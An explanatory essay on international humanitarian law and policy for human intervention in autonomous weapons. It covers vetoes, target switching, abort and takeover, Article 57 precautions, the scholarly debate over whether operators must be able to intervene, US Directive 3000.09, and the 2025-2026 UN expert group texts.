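# Human Intervention in Autonomous Weapons: Changing Targets, Stopping Attacks and Taking Control

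## What human intervention is and which legal duties it serves

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. The Phalanx, for example, is a radar-guided gun that shoots down missiles approaching a warship. It entered service with the US Navy in 1980, and more than twenty other states have since adopted it. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari 2026) describes how the gun searches, tracks, fires and checks whether it has destroyed the target, with no operator input during the engagement. Most autonomous weapons still allow a person to intervene. Human intervention is a direct human act that changes what the weapon does after activation, and it can be as small as removing one target from a list or as large as flying the weapon manually. It matters legally because international humanitarian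 law (IHL), the law of war, gives people duties that continue during an attack.

A hypothetical case shows the range of possible interventions. An army sends a loitering munition, a small armed aircraft that circles until it finds something to attack, to search a stretch of road for armoured vehicles. Its software matches a parked vehicle to the stored description. The operator sees a civilian ambulance pull up beside that vehicle on the video feed.

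If the munition has not begun its dive, the operator can block the attack, remove the vehicle from the target list so that the munition looks for another, or redraw the search area to exclude this part of the road. If the dive has begun, the operator can call it off. The operator can also switch off the munition's ability to attack anything, take over the aiming and bring it down in an empty field, or fly the aircraft by hand. If the operator does nothing, the attack goes ahead.

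### Why a weapon with an override still counts as autonomous

That last possibility makes the munition autonomous, because it can finish the attack without anyone's help. The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, which governs such weapons in the American forces, takes the same view. Its definition, reproduced in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), expressly includes "operator-supervised" weapons designed to let operators override them.

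The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) reaches the same result by explaining the phrase "without human intervention". In the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), the phrase means that after a person activates the weapon, sensor information triggers the use of force. The weapon compares that information with a generalised "target profile", such as the shape or radar signature of a type of military vehicle. The phrase therefore describes what triggers the attack and leaves open whether anyone could interrupt it. Bruun, Bo and Goussac (2023) make the same point in *Compliance with International Humanitarian Law*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. They write that an operator may supervise the weapon and keep the power to override it, but by default the weapon needs no human input to select a target or apply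 force to it.

This reading of the definition is also more practical, because one that excluded every weapon with an override would cover little besides mines. According to the ICRC, human operators supervise almost all autonomous weapons in real time and can intervene.

The UN's Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) discusses these weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Its chair used similar wording in a June 2026 draft that Sari quotes, but added "identify" before "select, and engage". That wording may still change, because states agreed in November 2026 to spend two years developing an instrument and left its legal nature open, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026).

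The boundary between autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons is harder to draw. Under the American directive, a semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives an example. A brigade launches a drone swarm at a particular formation of enemy tanks that reconnaissance spotted twenty minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered by the time the swarm arrives. If the drones then search the area for single tanks, it is unclear whether they are still attacking targets that an operator selected.

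Just Security concludes that autonomy also depends partly on the choice to let the weapon act. Anduril's Altius drones can reportedly carry out an entire mission alone, but the company's chief said in 2023 that an operator still makes the final decision to engage or abort. The conclusion seems right as a description of practice, but the directive's test is what a weapon "can" do, which, read literally, concerns only its capacity.

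Sari points out that even with a fully autonomous weapon, a person normally chooses the category of target, and the machine then finds members of it. In the invented case, the army chose "armoured vehicles" and the munition found this one. An operator can therefore intervene by changing the category or by rejecting the particular vehicle, and the effects differ considerably.

### Intervention and the wider control of weapons

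Armed forces control weapons in many ways that involve no contact with the weapon during an attack. In *Minimum levels of human intervention in autonomous attacks*, McFarland reserves the term "human intervention" for direct measures, meaning the steps of manually operating a weapon, such as assessing a target, aiming and pulling a trigger. He distinguishes these from the wider system of control, which includes legal reviews of weapons, training, rules of engagement (orders on when troops may use force) and the vetting of targets. The US Department of Defense's summary of its directive mostly concerns this wider system. For instance, it calls for a weapon to first be shown to work under realistic conditions.

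McFarland also argues, in a post on the ICRC's Humanitarian Law & Policy blog, that an autonomous weapon remains under human control even when nobody is watching it. He reasons that because people wrote the software, the weapon selects targets through a human process fixed in advance. On this view, a commander chooses between a human decision made "live" and a human decision process stored as code. One reader objected that programmers can hardly control a machine that keeps learning after they finish their work. McFarland replied that developers would have to limit what the machine could learn and verify the result, but he granted that some questions remained open, including whether each significant new behaviour would need its own legal review.

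His argument usefully corrects talk of machines taking over decisions, but it does little to address the danger to the people in the ambulance, because nobody who wrote the software or drew the search area knew that an ambulance would stop there at that minute. In *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?*, Amoroso and Tamburrini raise much the same objection to a Dutch government position that places human control at the planning stage. They accept that planning can suffice for targets that commanders know to exist and can map with reasonable certainty. But it helps little with targets that appear during the operation, and a loitering weapon may stay in the air long enough for the conditions that justified its release to disappear.

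Good planning can make intervention unnecessary, for example when a weapon is used only over empty sea, where there are no civilians to protect. The ICRC reports that militaries use most autonomous weapons only where civilians are absent, or where barriers or other measures keep them out.

The table lists the direct acts of intervention, roughly from smallest to largest. The right-hand column shows what a weapon usually keeps doing in each case, though this varies with its design.

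| Intervention | What the human changes | What the machine keeps doing |
|---|---|---|
| Veto | Blocks one proposed engagement before the weapon fires or commits | Searches, tracks and goes on to other engagements |
| Target switching | Removes, replaces or reorders the targets the weapon has selected | Navigates, tracks and attacks the targets that remain |
| Changed mission limits | Alters the area, time, target types or number of engagements | Selects and attacks by itself within the new limits |
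| Abort | Ends an engagement already under way | Returns to searching, if the weapon can be used again |
| Deactivation | Switches off the ability to attack | May still fly, sense and report |
| Partial takeover | Moves some functions, such as aiming or firing, to manual control | Performs the remaining functions, such as flight or tracking |
| Full takeover | Moves all functions to manual control | Carries out the operator's commands |

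Designers have to account for gaps that the smaller acts can leave. A veto stops one engagement, but unless the software records the refusal, the munition may select the same vehicle again a minute later, with the ambulance still beside it. Removing the vehicle from the target list prevents this. A new search area may apply only to future selections, in which case it would not stop a dive that has already begun.

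### Sharkey's five levels

The roboticist Noel Sharkey devised a better-known scale of human control, with five levels. Amoroso and Tamburrini adopt it with slight changes, mainly to the fourth and fifth levels. The right-hand column below is an addition to their scheme.

| Level | Standing arrangement | If the human does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | A human selects the target and starts the attack | No attack |
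| L2 | A program suggests targets and a human chooses among them | No attack |
| L3 | A program selects the target and a human must approve the attack | No attack |
| L4 | A program selects and engages; a supervising human can override it and abort | The attack goes ahead |
| L5 | A program selects and attacks on the basis of goals set at planning or activation, with no further human involvement | The attack goes ahead |

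The levels describe how an army has divided the work between person and machine in advance, while interventions are actions a person takes on a particular occasion. Two weapons at L4 may offer very different controls. The munition over the road operates at L4, but its operator may be able to remove a single vehicle from the target list or may only be able to shut the whole weapon down.

An intervention can also change a weapon's level. An L4 weapon becomes an L1 weapon while an operator has full manual control. Intervention may still be needed at L1. A soldier who personally picks the target and launches a missile may see the same ambulance arrive while the missile is in flight, and as McFarland notes, not every missile accepts guidance after launch.

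L3 and L4 are easy to confuse because a human can prevent an attack at both levels. The difference is that an L3 weapon attacks only after a human approves, while an L4 weapon attacks unless a human stops it. At L4, the attack therefore goes ahead if the operator is distracted or the radio link is broken.

Amoroso and Tamburrini use the levels to propose which arrangements the law should permit. Their default is L1 or L2, with internationally agreed exceptions that depend on the weapon's mission, surroundings and way of working. They would accept L4 for systems such as the Phalanx that defend occupied sites or vehicles, and they reject L5. They treat loitering as a reason for more human control, so under their proposal the munition in the example should probably never have been operating at L4 on a road that civilians use. Their proposal covers the army's choice of arrangement, but an operator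 who is already watching the screen has to turn to the rules on the conduct of attacks for guidance.

### Distinction, proportionality and precautions

Distinction requires the parties to a conflict to tell civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. It also protects fighters who are out of the fight because they are wounded, sick or trying to surrender. A related rule bans indiscriminate attacks, including attacks with a weapon that nobody can direct at a specific military objective.

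Proportionality forbids an attack on a lawful target if the expected civilian deaths, injuries and damage would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage that the attacker anticipates. The comparison rests on what the attacker expects before the attack, so a bad outcome does not by itself prove a breach.

Precautions are the practical steps that make the other two rules work. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a treaty of 1977 that supplements the Geneva Conventions, sets them out. It begins with a general duty to take constant care to spare civilians and civilian objects. As Bruun and colleagues summarise it, those who plan or decide on an attack must then:

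- do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective and has no special protection;
- take all feasible precautions in choosing weapons and methods, so as to avoid or at least minimise civilian harm;
- refrain from launching an attack that they expect to cause excessive civilian harm.

Once the attack is under way, the attackers have a further duty to cancel or suspend it if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or has special protection, or that the expected civilian harm would be excessive. Article 57 also calls for advance warning to civilians where circumstances permit. Where several targets offer a similar military advantage, it requires attackers to choose the one that endangers civilians least.

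In the road example, the ambulance has special protection as a medical transport, but the munition has selected the vehicle beside it. If that vehicle is an enemy armoured vehicle, an ambulance parking there does not change its status. The operator mainly has to judge whether the attack is proportionate, which depends on the facts. Killing an ambulance crew to destroy an idle troop carrier would be very hard to justify, but the attack could be proportionate if the vehicle were about to fire on a crowded town. The ambulance is also evidence that there may be wounded soldiers there, whom the operator must not target.

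The duty to minimise civilian harm applies even when the expected harm is not excessive, and interventions short of cancelling the attack can help meet it. A short suspension might let the ambulance drive off. Target switching might send the munition to a second armoured vehicle a kilometre away, which Article 57 requires if the military advantage is similar and the danger to civilians is less. An operator who can only shut the weapon down can still cancel the attack, but cannot suspend it or switch targets.

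Lawyers disagree about how much of this work a commander can finish before activating the weapon. The ICRC wants commanders to assess in advance whether every strike the weapon might carry out would be lawful. Sari argues that the duty to verify applies to the actual person or object the weapon selects, so it cannot end when someone switches the weapon on. Lawyers also disagree about whether the law therefore requires a working means of intervention.

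States that have not joined the Protocol, such as the United States, have matching duties under customary international law, which arises from the general practice of states and binds them without a treaty. Bruun and colleagues pair Article 57 with Rules 15 to 19 of the ICRC's study of customary law. Rule 16 covers verifying targets, and Rule 19 covers cancelling or suspending an attack.

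## Whether the law of war requires an operator to be able to intervene

No treaty on the law of war specifies how far an operator must be able to intervene in an attack by an autonomous weapon. McFarland finds no reference to these weapons in any such treaty or in customary law, and very little about how people must control weapons of any kind. Article 57 does not mention a video feed, a radio link or an abort button. Anyone who claims that the law requires them has to infer this from the duties it imposes.

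### McFarland's inference

McFarland starts from the premise that IHL places duties on people, both those who "plan or decide upon an attack" and those who carry it out. He argues that these people must keep the practical ability to perform their duties, even when software takes over part of the work. In his view, this requires enough information about the attack, the weapon's behaviour and its interaction with targets and surroundings. They also need enough power over the weapon to change what it does when circumstances change.

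For the loitering munition over the road, this means the operator must be able to learn about the ambulance and respond. The operator needs both a view of the road, such as a video feed, and a way to command the munition, such as an abort button, because either is of little use without the other.

McFarland's argument depends mainly on the claim that people who have a duty must also keep the ability to perform it. The law does not normally require people to do the impossible, but McFarland argues that this does not excuse those responsible for a munition that cannot be recalled if they themselves gave up the ability to recall it. Similarly, a doctor on call could hardly defend missing an emergency by saying that she had switched off her phone.

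Even so, the argument requires only that personnel be able to intervene enough to meet the obligations they normally bear in the operation. If they can meet all of them before launch, it requires no control afterwards. The control needed therefore depends on which duties continue after launch and how much they require. McFarland admits that this is hard to quantify and proposes treating it as a matter of managing the risk of violations.

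### The case against a requirement

Armies have long used weapons that nobody can call back. A gun crew has no control over a shell once it leaves the barrel. McFarland concedes that this is also true of some missiles, and adds that mines may lie unattended for a long time. In *Out of the Loop*, Schmitt and Thurnher (2013) class "fire and forget" missiles among the semi-autonomous weapons that are common in modern warfare. Such a missile locks onto a target that a pilot has identified and then attacks it without human involvement. If Article 57 required attackers to be able to cancel every attack until impact, it would outlaw most artillery.

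The drafting history also counts against a strict requirement. Sari recounts that one version of the ICRC's draft would have obliged attackers to "ensure" that they had duly identified their targets as military. Britain objected that this was unrealistically absolute, and the negotiators settled on requiring attackers to do everything "feasible". Britain, Canada, Germany, Italy and the Netherlands declared when they ratified the Protocol that "feasible" means practicable or practically possible in the circumstances, including military ones. A commander may therefore weigh the danger to friendly troops and other demands on scarce reconnaissance aircraft.

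Schmitt and Thurnher describe several drawbacks of keeping an operator in contact with a weapon. An enemy can jam the link or attack it by cyber means, and an aircraft that depends on the link cannot operate without it. They expect combat to become too fast for operators to follow, and they cite an estimate that a single Predator drone needs at least fifty-five people to operate it. They use these points to explain why the United States will probably give up keeping a human in the loop, but a commander could also use them to argue that keeping an operator in contact with a weapon is not feasible.

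Jensen (2020), in *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict*, argues that the fixation on human control overlooks the main question, which is whether a weapon can select and attack targets lawfully. He reads Article 57 as prescribing an analysis that a machine may one day carry out as well as a person or better. He wants the standard to be the "best application possible" rather than the best "humanly possible". He quotes the Pentagon's general counsel, who in 2019 called human control a useful means but not an end in itself. If that is right, an override could make matters worse, since a poorly informed operator might divert a weapon from a lawful target to an unlawful one.

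These arguments refute any claim that the law always requires an override, but they are compatible with a need for supervision in particular attacks. Schmitt and Thurnher are arguing against a ban, and they accept that some autonomous weapons would be unlawful in themselves and that the law would severely limit the use of certain others. They wrote in 2013 that no fully autonomous weapon had gone beyond the design stage, but they classed the Phalanx separately, as an automatic defence. The ICRC now counts such defences, and certain loitering munitions already in use, as autonomous weapons.

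Jensen's argument relies heavily on future machines. He quotes the computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who doubts that a system can learn proportionality from precise labels when the rule is deliberately vague. Jensen answers that such technological and conceptual limits are not an insurmountable legal obstacle. He may be right, but they could still make it unlawful to let today's weapons operate alone.

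Jensen's treatment of constant care is less convincing. He relies on the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, a restatement of the law on cyber operations by a group of experts that included him. The group held that constant care requires awareness of the situation at all times, not only during preparation, and that everyone involved in the operation must discharge the duty. Jensen concludes that military operators must ensure that the autonomous system "can exercise constant care". But the experts placed the duty on people, so his conclusion follows only if people can discharge it through a machine, and McFarland's critics and supporters disagree about whether they can.

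### Whether a duty to cancel includes a duty to stay able to cancel

The duty to cancel or suspend an attack applies when a problem "becomes apparent". Read narrowly, it begins only when somebody notices the problem. An artillery officer who hears about an ambulance while the shell is in the air commits no breach by failing to stop it, because the shell can no longer be stopped. The customary version, Rule 19 of the ICRC's study, makes this limit explicit by requiring parties to do "everything feasible" to cancel or suspend an attack. The treaty clause lacks those words, which supports McFarland's argument a little, though reading the clause as demanding the impossible would be odd. The clause also doesn't specify who must cancel the attack, so a weapon that stopped its own attack might satisfy it.

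Taken alone, however, the narrow reading would let an army escape the duty by buying weapons that send nothing back to their operators, because then no problem would ever become apparent. According to Sari, the ICRC's 1973 commentary on the draft explained why those who launch an attack have separate obligations from those who plan it: earlier observations may prove partly wrong, and circumstances may have changed profoundly since the planning. A rule written for that situation makes little sense unless someone is still checking for such errors and changes.

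National military manuals also treat verification as continuous. The British manual requires commanders to keep reviewing target lists and gives the example of a headquarters that stops being a military objective once the formation moves out. The Danish and Norwegian manuals require continual reassessment until the attack. But these requirements mainly concern when a commander should hold fire, and they do not establish that a weapon already in flight must accept a recall order.

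A more promising basis is the duty to take all feasible precautions in choosing weapons and methods. By choosing a weapon, the commander also decides whether the attack can be cancelled. If the situation around the target may well change before impact, and a recallable weapon is available with little military disadvantage, choosing one that nobody can recall would be hard to defend. The power to recall would add very little for a shell that will land within a minute on a position that observers are watching. On this reading, the law requires preserving the means to notice changes and cancel an attack, but only as far as is feasible. This is an inference from how the parts of Article 57 fit together, not a settled rule.

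How long the duty to cancel applies also depends on when an autonomous attack begins, which lawyers dispute. The ICRC considers each engagement an attack that starts when a person activates the weapon. The munition's whole flight over the road would then be part of the attack, and the duty to cancel would apply throughout. If the attack starts only when the weapon selects a particular vehicle, the duty to cancel may apply only in the last few seconds, and the duties of constant care and verification would have to cover the search.

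The ICRC combines this view of the timing with a call for commanders to assess every strike in advance, allowing for all reasonably foreseeable changes. It also wants a new treaty to require effective supervision and timely intervention. This is weak evidence of some doubt that existing law already requires them, because the ICRC presents the new rules partly as clarifying existing ones.

### Why an autonomous weapon may differ from a shell

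SIPRI (2020), the Stockholm peace research institute, describes a concern that autonomy creates more distance "in time, space and understanding" between the decision to use force and its consequences. If it does, the long acceptance of shells and missiles that cannot be stopped after launch may be weaker evidence than it seems that the law does not require an operator to be able to intervene.

The most obvious difference is how long the weapon can search. The Israeli Harpy is a loitering munition that searches for enemy radars. Sari contrasts it with the HARM, an anti-radiation missile that a crew fires at a chosen radar and that has only a short flight to find it. The Harpy can search for two and a half hours, and a newer model, the Harpy NG, can search for up to nine, according to a source Jensen quotes. After hours of searching, what a commander knew about a road at launch may no longer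 be true.

During a nine-hour flight over an empty stretch of sea, however, there may be no change that affects whether a strike is lawful. Mines can stay in place far longer, but they are a poor precedent for doing without supervision. As the ICRC recalls, states first restricted anti-personnel mines and then agreed a treaty banning them because of their indiscriminate effects. The United States and some other states have not joined the treaty.

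A wider search area raises a similar problem, because the commander has to know about every place the weapon might strike. This is easy for open water and very hard for a district with roads, houses and clinics.

The later choice of target is the difference that Sari examines most closely. He divides the duty of verification into four tasks:

- gathering information about a possible target;
- assessing how reliable that information is;
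- deciding whether the object is legally a military objective;
- confirming that the object about to be hit is the one that passed those checks.

He considers a judgement about the category of target insufficient, because knowing that rocket launchers are military objectives does not establish whether an object detected by a sensor is a rocket launcher or a lorry. He cites the *Strugar* case, about the shelling of Dubrovnik's Old Town, in which the trial judges looked for credible intelligence about the specific target and found none.

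A crew firing a shell or a fire-and-forget missile has a particular target in mind and can check it before firing, but someone who activates a Harpy has no particular target to check yet. Sari applies the same reasoning to proportionality, because nobody can estimate the harm around an unknown target, and to the duty to choose the least harmful of several similar targets.

Unlike McFarland, he does not require a human to stay in contact with the weapon. In his view, the verification rule does not reserve these tasks for people, and those who plan an attack may use a machine to carry them out. With the Harpy, people decide in advance that hostile air-defence radars are lawful targets and load their signatures. The weapon then gathers signals, matches them to those signatures and confirms the target. Its manufacturer states that it aborts automatically if the radar stops emitting.

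Matching a radar emission works fairly well for confirming the target, because the emission is the feature that defines the target category. Sari contrasts a weapon that does this with a hypothetical munition modelled on the SPICE-250, a guided bomb with image recognition, sent to find both mobile air-defence systems and self-propelled guns. This munition would depend on learned features that are only proxies for the legally relevant ones. It would also have to rank the targets it found and track one of them until impact. With either weapon, a match does not show whether civilians are nearby, so confirming the target does not complete the legal assessment.

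Sari sees three ways to meet the duties that remain after activation. The weapon can send its sensor information to people who make the judgement, which causes delay. The software can make the judgement itself, though he reports near-universal agreement that current AI is not sophisticated enough to judge proportionality. Or designers can program the weapon to break off the attack whenever it detects a risk to civilians. This would make the weapon much less useful, and it would still struggle to avoid all damage to civilian objects. A munition of this last type flying over the road would turn away when it recognised the ambulance, even if nobody was watching.

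Feasibility then limits how much an army may delegate. Sari holds that, other things being equal, the law requires people to be involved if they can feasibly verify a target with more confidence than the system can. He would allow the system to perform all four tasks if involving people would slow the attack until its military advantage had practically gone. Even then, the system must be able to verify targets to the required standard, and the military benefit must outweigh the likely humanitarian harm.

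Sari's criticism of the ICRC follows from the same analysis. If only humans may make the legal assessments, and must make them before activation, no autonomous weapon could be lawful, because nobody can check a target that the weapon has not yet found. Some scholars accept that result, but the ICRC does not. It could reply that strict limits can make every possible target acceptable in advance, for example when a ship's gun may fire only at incoming missiles over an empty sea. There, the two positions lead to much the same practice. On a road that civilians use, advance approval would depend on guesses about who might stop where, so Sari's objection is much stronger.

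### What both sides can accept

Both sides can accept that the degree of intervention the law requires may vary from weapon to weapon. Jensen's position still holds people responsible, because he reads the phrase "plan or decide" as covering those who order autonomous weapons into battle. They must therefore answer for whether the weapon can comply with the law. McFarland's supporters can accept that a weapon needs no live link if nothing an operator could learn or do during the attack would affect whether the attack is lawful.

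Both sides can also accept that an operator who sees that an attack has become unlawful and can stop it must do so. A commander who expects an attack to cause excessive civilian harm may not launch it, even if the weapon has an abort button.

The arguments lead to nearly the same practical result today for the munition over the road. If its software cannot recognise the ambulance and judge what its presence means for the attack, either an operator must be able to watch and intervene, or the weapon must reliably break off when civilians or protected vehicles appear. If neither is possible, the army should not send it there. Jensen's own test supports this, because a weapon fails that test if it cannot comply with the law on its own.

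Jensen and McFarland would still disagree about a future weapon that proved better than people at verifying targets and weighing civilian harm. Jensen would let it work alone. McFarland would ask what the people responsible for it could know and change, though he accepts that autonomy may reduce the need for direct intervention without making a violation more likely.

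## What national policy and the UN talks ask for

US Directive 3000.09 and the texts that the GGE worked out in Geneva from 2024 to 2026 deal with intervention more directly than the treaties do. The directive binds US forces as a matter of policy. The GGE texts are not binding, but they show what states were prepared to accept.

### The American directive

The edition in force dates from January 2023. Scharre (2023), of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, reproduced the text with comments. The policy covers weapons from design through to use, including guided munitions that can select targets automatically. Designers must allow for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The US government explained in 2018 that the appropriate level can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and functions of the same weapon. The phrase does not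 require manual control, and the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) points out that, contrary to a number of news reports, US policy does not prohibit autonomous weapons.

The directive is more specific about how an engagement must end. A weapon must complete its engagements within the time, area and other limits that its commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must end the engagement or obtain further input from an operator before continuing. Suppose the commander limited the munition over the road to ninety minutes and a four-kilometre stretch. After ninety minutes, it would have to end the engagement or get an operator's input before continuing. The ambulance's arrival would trigger neither response unless the developers had made the presence of protected vehicles one of the limits and given the software a way to detect them. The rule requires the weapon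 to stop itself but adds little to the operator's ability to stop it.

That power comes from two other provisions. The first requires the weapon's interface to give trained operators clear procedures for activating and deactivating its functions. Because it refers to functions, an operator might switch off the munition's ability to attack and leave it flying. The second requires developers who use AI to keep the ability to disengage or deactivate a deployed system that shows unintended behaviour. This provision is aimed at malfunctions. A munition that dives on a real armoured vehicle beside an ambulance is behaving as its designers intended, so a shut-off that works only when the software reports a fault would not stop it. Neither provision sets a time within which the command must take effect.

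The Pentagon addressed lost communications in the directive's first edition, in 2012. If a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform lost its link, it was not to start selecting targets that no authorised operator had already chosen. This rule prevents a semi-autonomous weapon from becoming autonomous by accident, but it doesn't help with a weapon that was meant to be autonomous. Once such a weapon loses its link, operators have to rely on the limits on time and area. According to the Congressional Research Service, part of the military appeal of autonomous weapons is that they could operate where communications are degraded or denied.

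Supervision by an operator can also shorten the approval process. Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior Pentagon officials before formal development and again before fielding, in addition to the ordinary weapons review. The directive exempts operator-supervised weapons from this senior review if they defend crewed bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks and engage only objects such as missiles. The 2023 edition extended the exemption to supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles and vessels. The Phalanx closely fits the exemption, but the munition over the road does not, because it goes out to search for targets.

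The exemption gives developers a reason to include an override, but operators of the weapons it covers have very little time to use one, perhaps a few seconds when a gun is firing at an incoming missile. The low risk of the task therefore justifies the exemption better than the supervision does. A gun that fires only at incoming missiles endangers few civilians in most settings, whether or not an operator is watching.

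The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review when there is an urgent military need. The defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026 requires the department to notify Congress of any waiver. This requirement does not change the rules on intervention. Under an earlier act, the department must tell the defence committees within thirty days if it changes the directive, and explain why.

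### The December 2025 rolling text

The GGE kept a working draft that delegates called the rolling text. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December, set out wording on which the group had provisionally found consensus ("LAWS" stands for lethal autonomous weapon systems). Nothing was final until the group had agreed on everything. Under this draft, lawful use needs "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which states should ensure through measures that include:

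- a responsible chain of command, with a human assessing the legal obligations;
- limits on target types, duration, area and the number of engagements the weapon can undertake autonomously;
- no significant change to the mission parameters by the system without human intervention, including through real-time machine learning;
- timely deactivation "and/or" a mechanism for self-destruction, self-deactivation or self-neutralisation;
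- a defined perimeter and a restriction to military objects.

Only the measures on mission parameters and deactivation deal directly with what happens after activation, and both require less than they may seem to. The measure on mission parameters would stop the munition from changing its own parameters, for example by reclassifying lorries as armoured vehicles, but it would not require that anyone be able to change the target type or search area in flight. A weapon that nobody could communicate with after launch would comply as long as its parameters stayed fixed.

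The text on deactivation uses "and/or", so a state could comply by fitting the munition with a timer that disarms it after two hours and leaving out the radio receiver. The timer would limit how long the munition endangers anyone, but it could not respond to the ambulance.

The American directive is stricter on this point, because a timer alone cannot meet its provisions on deactivation. On machine learning, the directive requires developers to retest a weapon if learning changes its operating state, while the December draft called for human intervention before the system could significantly alter its mission. A weapon might need both, since retesting checks whether the changed software works, not whether the commander wanted a different mission.

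### The 2026 drafts and the adopted report

The group's chair issued a draft final report in July 2026, suggested changes in early August and circulated a revised draft on 3 September. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists the final report as CCW/GGE.1/2026/3. The group adopted it by consensus, according to the United Nations (2026) transcript of a preparatory meeting the following week.

Much of the evidence for how the measures changed comes from transcripts of the debates in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). The transcripts were produced by speech-recognition software and are not official records. They omit the letters of some sub-paragraphs and sometimes turn "LAWS" into "loss". Two written submissions on the July draft help fill the gaps: Human Rights Watch's statement, *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts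 on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), and the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). The main published summary of the adopted report is Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026).

| Measure | December 2025 | Drafts of July to September 2026 | Adopted report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of command | Includes human assessment of legal obligations and due regard for ethics | Kept | Human Rights Watch reports that the reference to ethics has gone |
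| Mission limits | Target types, duration, area, number of engagements | July draft kept the number of engagements; August suggestions dropped it | Unclear whether the number returned |
| Changes to mission parameters | No significant change by the system without human intervention | A human must carry out or authorise a substantial change; "material" apparently replaced "substantial" on 3 September | Apparently kept, since Türkiye interpreted it on 4 September |
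| Deactivation | Timely deactivation "and/or" self-acting mechanisms | Timely deactivation or neutralisation | Exact wording unclear |
| Perimeter and military objects | Included | July draft had no restriction to military objects | No sign that the restriction returned |

The debates and summaries do not establish the exact wording of each measure in the adopted report, so anyone writing a specification should take the wording from the report itself.

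The change to the deactivation measure could be important. According to delegates, the summer version no longer had a separate list of self-acting mechanisms. The natural reading of "can be deactivated or neutralised in a timely manner" is that somebody can switch the weapon off, although a state could argue that a built-in timer also neutralises it.

Human Rights Watch calls the adopted report significantly watered down, but credits it with affirming that compliance with international law requires human control and judgement. The group blames certain states, including Russia and the United States, for the loss of other provisions, among them references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. These properties also matter for intervention, because an operator who cannot tell what a weapon will do next has little basis for deciding whether to stop it.

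The chair also put on record an understanding that applies to the example of the scattered tank formation discussed earlier. According to the United Nations transcript of 4 September, the group's working characterisation of these weapons depends on what a system is capable of doing. A "specific group of targets" means one that the personnel determined, such as a particular formation they identified. If they give the weapon only a class of targets and it determines which objects to attack, the weapon counts as autonomous. Drones sent to attack any tank in the area would therefore fall within the characterisation, but drones that could recognise members of the original formation and were still following them might not.

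### What governments disagreed about

The debate of 1 September was largely about an Irish proposal that people must remain able to put their legal judgements into effect "throughout the operation of the system". Singapore said this seemed to imply constant human control, which contradicted the idea of autonomy. It gave the example of air defence, where threats arrive within seconds and an operator could hardly intervene meaningfully. Finland added that every weapon has a point after which no person can abort the attack, though it thought the software aboard an autonomous weapon could still do so.

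Norway, which proposed similar wording, replied that this misread the proposal. It argued that if the law requires a judgement at some point, people must be able to apply that judgement to the weapon at that point. Norway considered a decision before activation sufficient in some cases but not in all, because the duty of constant care requires reassessment when circumstances change. This is close to McFarland's inference. It answers Singapore's objection fairly well when the last few seconds of a missile interception require no new legal judgement.

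The United States had suggested that people could give effect to their judgements through direct or indirect control, including measures taken before the weapon is used. Pakistan welcomed the idea but warned that if the requirement meant only that personnel act with care, a diligent commander would satisfy it whatever the weapon could do. It distinguished care, a standard of conduct, from capacity, an ability to act. Israel, further from the Irish position, argued that people can exercise judgement through design, operational parameters, mission planning and the decision to activate, without continuous supervision.

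States also disagreed about whether the measures were obligations. The ICRC told the group that they were a minimum and that all of them were necessary for every autonomous weapon, though the details would vary. It pointed out that some measures already used the word "can", which meant that users had to be able to limit or deactivate a weapon but did not have to do so each time. Israel, Canada and Australia opposed making every measure mandatory. The ICRC also said that IHL requires people to control a weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack, but does not necessarily require direct human control over the weapon itself.

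In its working paper, the ICRC asked the group to ban autonomous weapons that target people and to allow their use only against objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. It contrasted these with a civilian bus that temporarily carries soldiers but returns to civilian use before the strike. A tank rarely changes status in that way, so the restriction would remove one reason for an operator to intervene, although people who come near the tank would still be in danger.

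Human Rights Watch supported the ban on targeting people and urged the group to keep the measures on intervention. It described the measure on mission parameters as an assurance that only a human can change the system's targets and mission. Belgium feared that the wording allowed any human to approve a change, even someone at the manufacturer, and asked that approval come from a person operating the system. Others found the measure too strict. China worried that it could lead to constant human control. Israel wanted to prohibit only changes that would violate IHL, so that a weapon could update itself within legal and technical limits set in advance. The United States called the measure problematic in practice and in law.

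Belgium's concern seems justified. Someone at a factory would know nothing about the ambulance, and could approve a new target type without being able to judge its consequences on that road. Israel's alternative would work only if the weapon could identify unlawful changes. The doubts about whether software can make legal assessments apply to anything beyond routine adjustments.

The American delegation also objected to the word "timely" in the deactivation measure, because IHL sets no abstract time limit on how long a weapon may operate. It suggested instead, drawing on the convention's protocol on mines, that states should where feasible neutralise or deactivate a weapon that no longer serves the military purpose for which they activated it. This wording fits a munition left circling after its mission is over, but not the road example, where the munition still has a military purpose and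 the reason to switch it off is that an ambulance has arrived.

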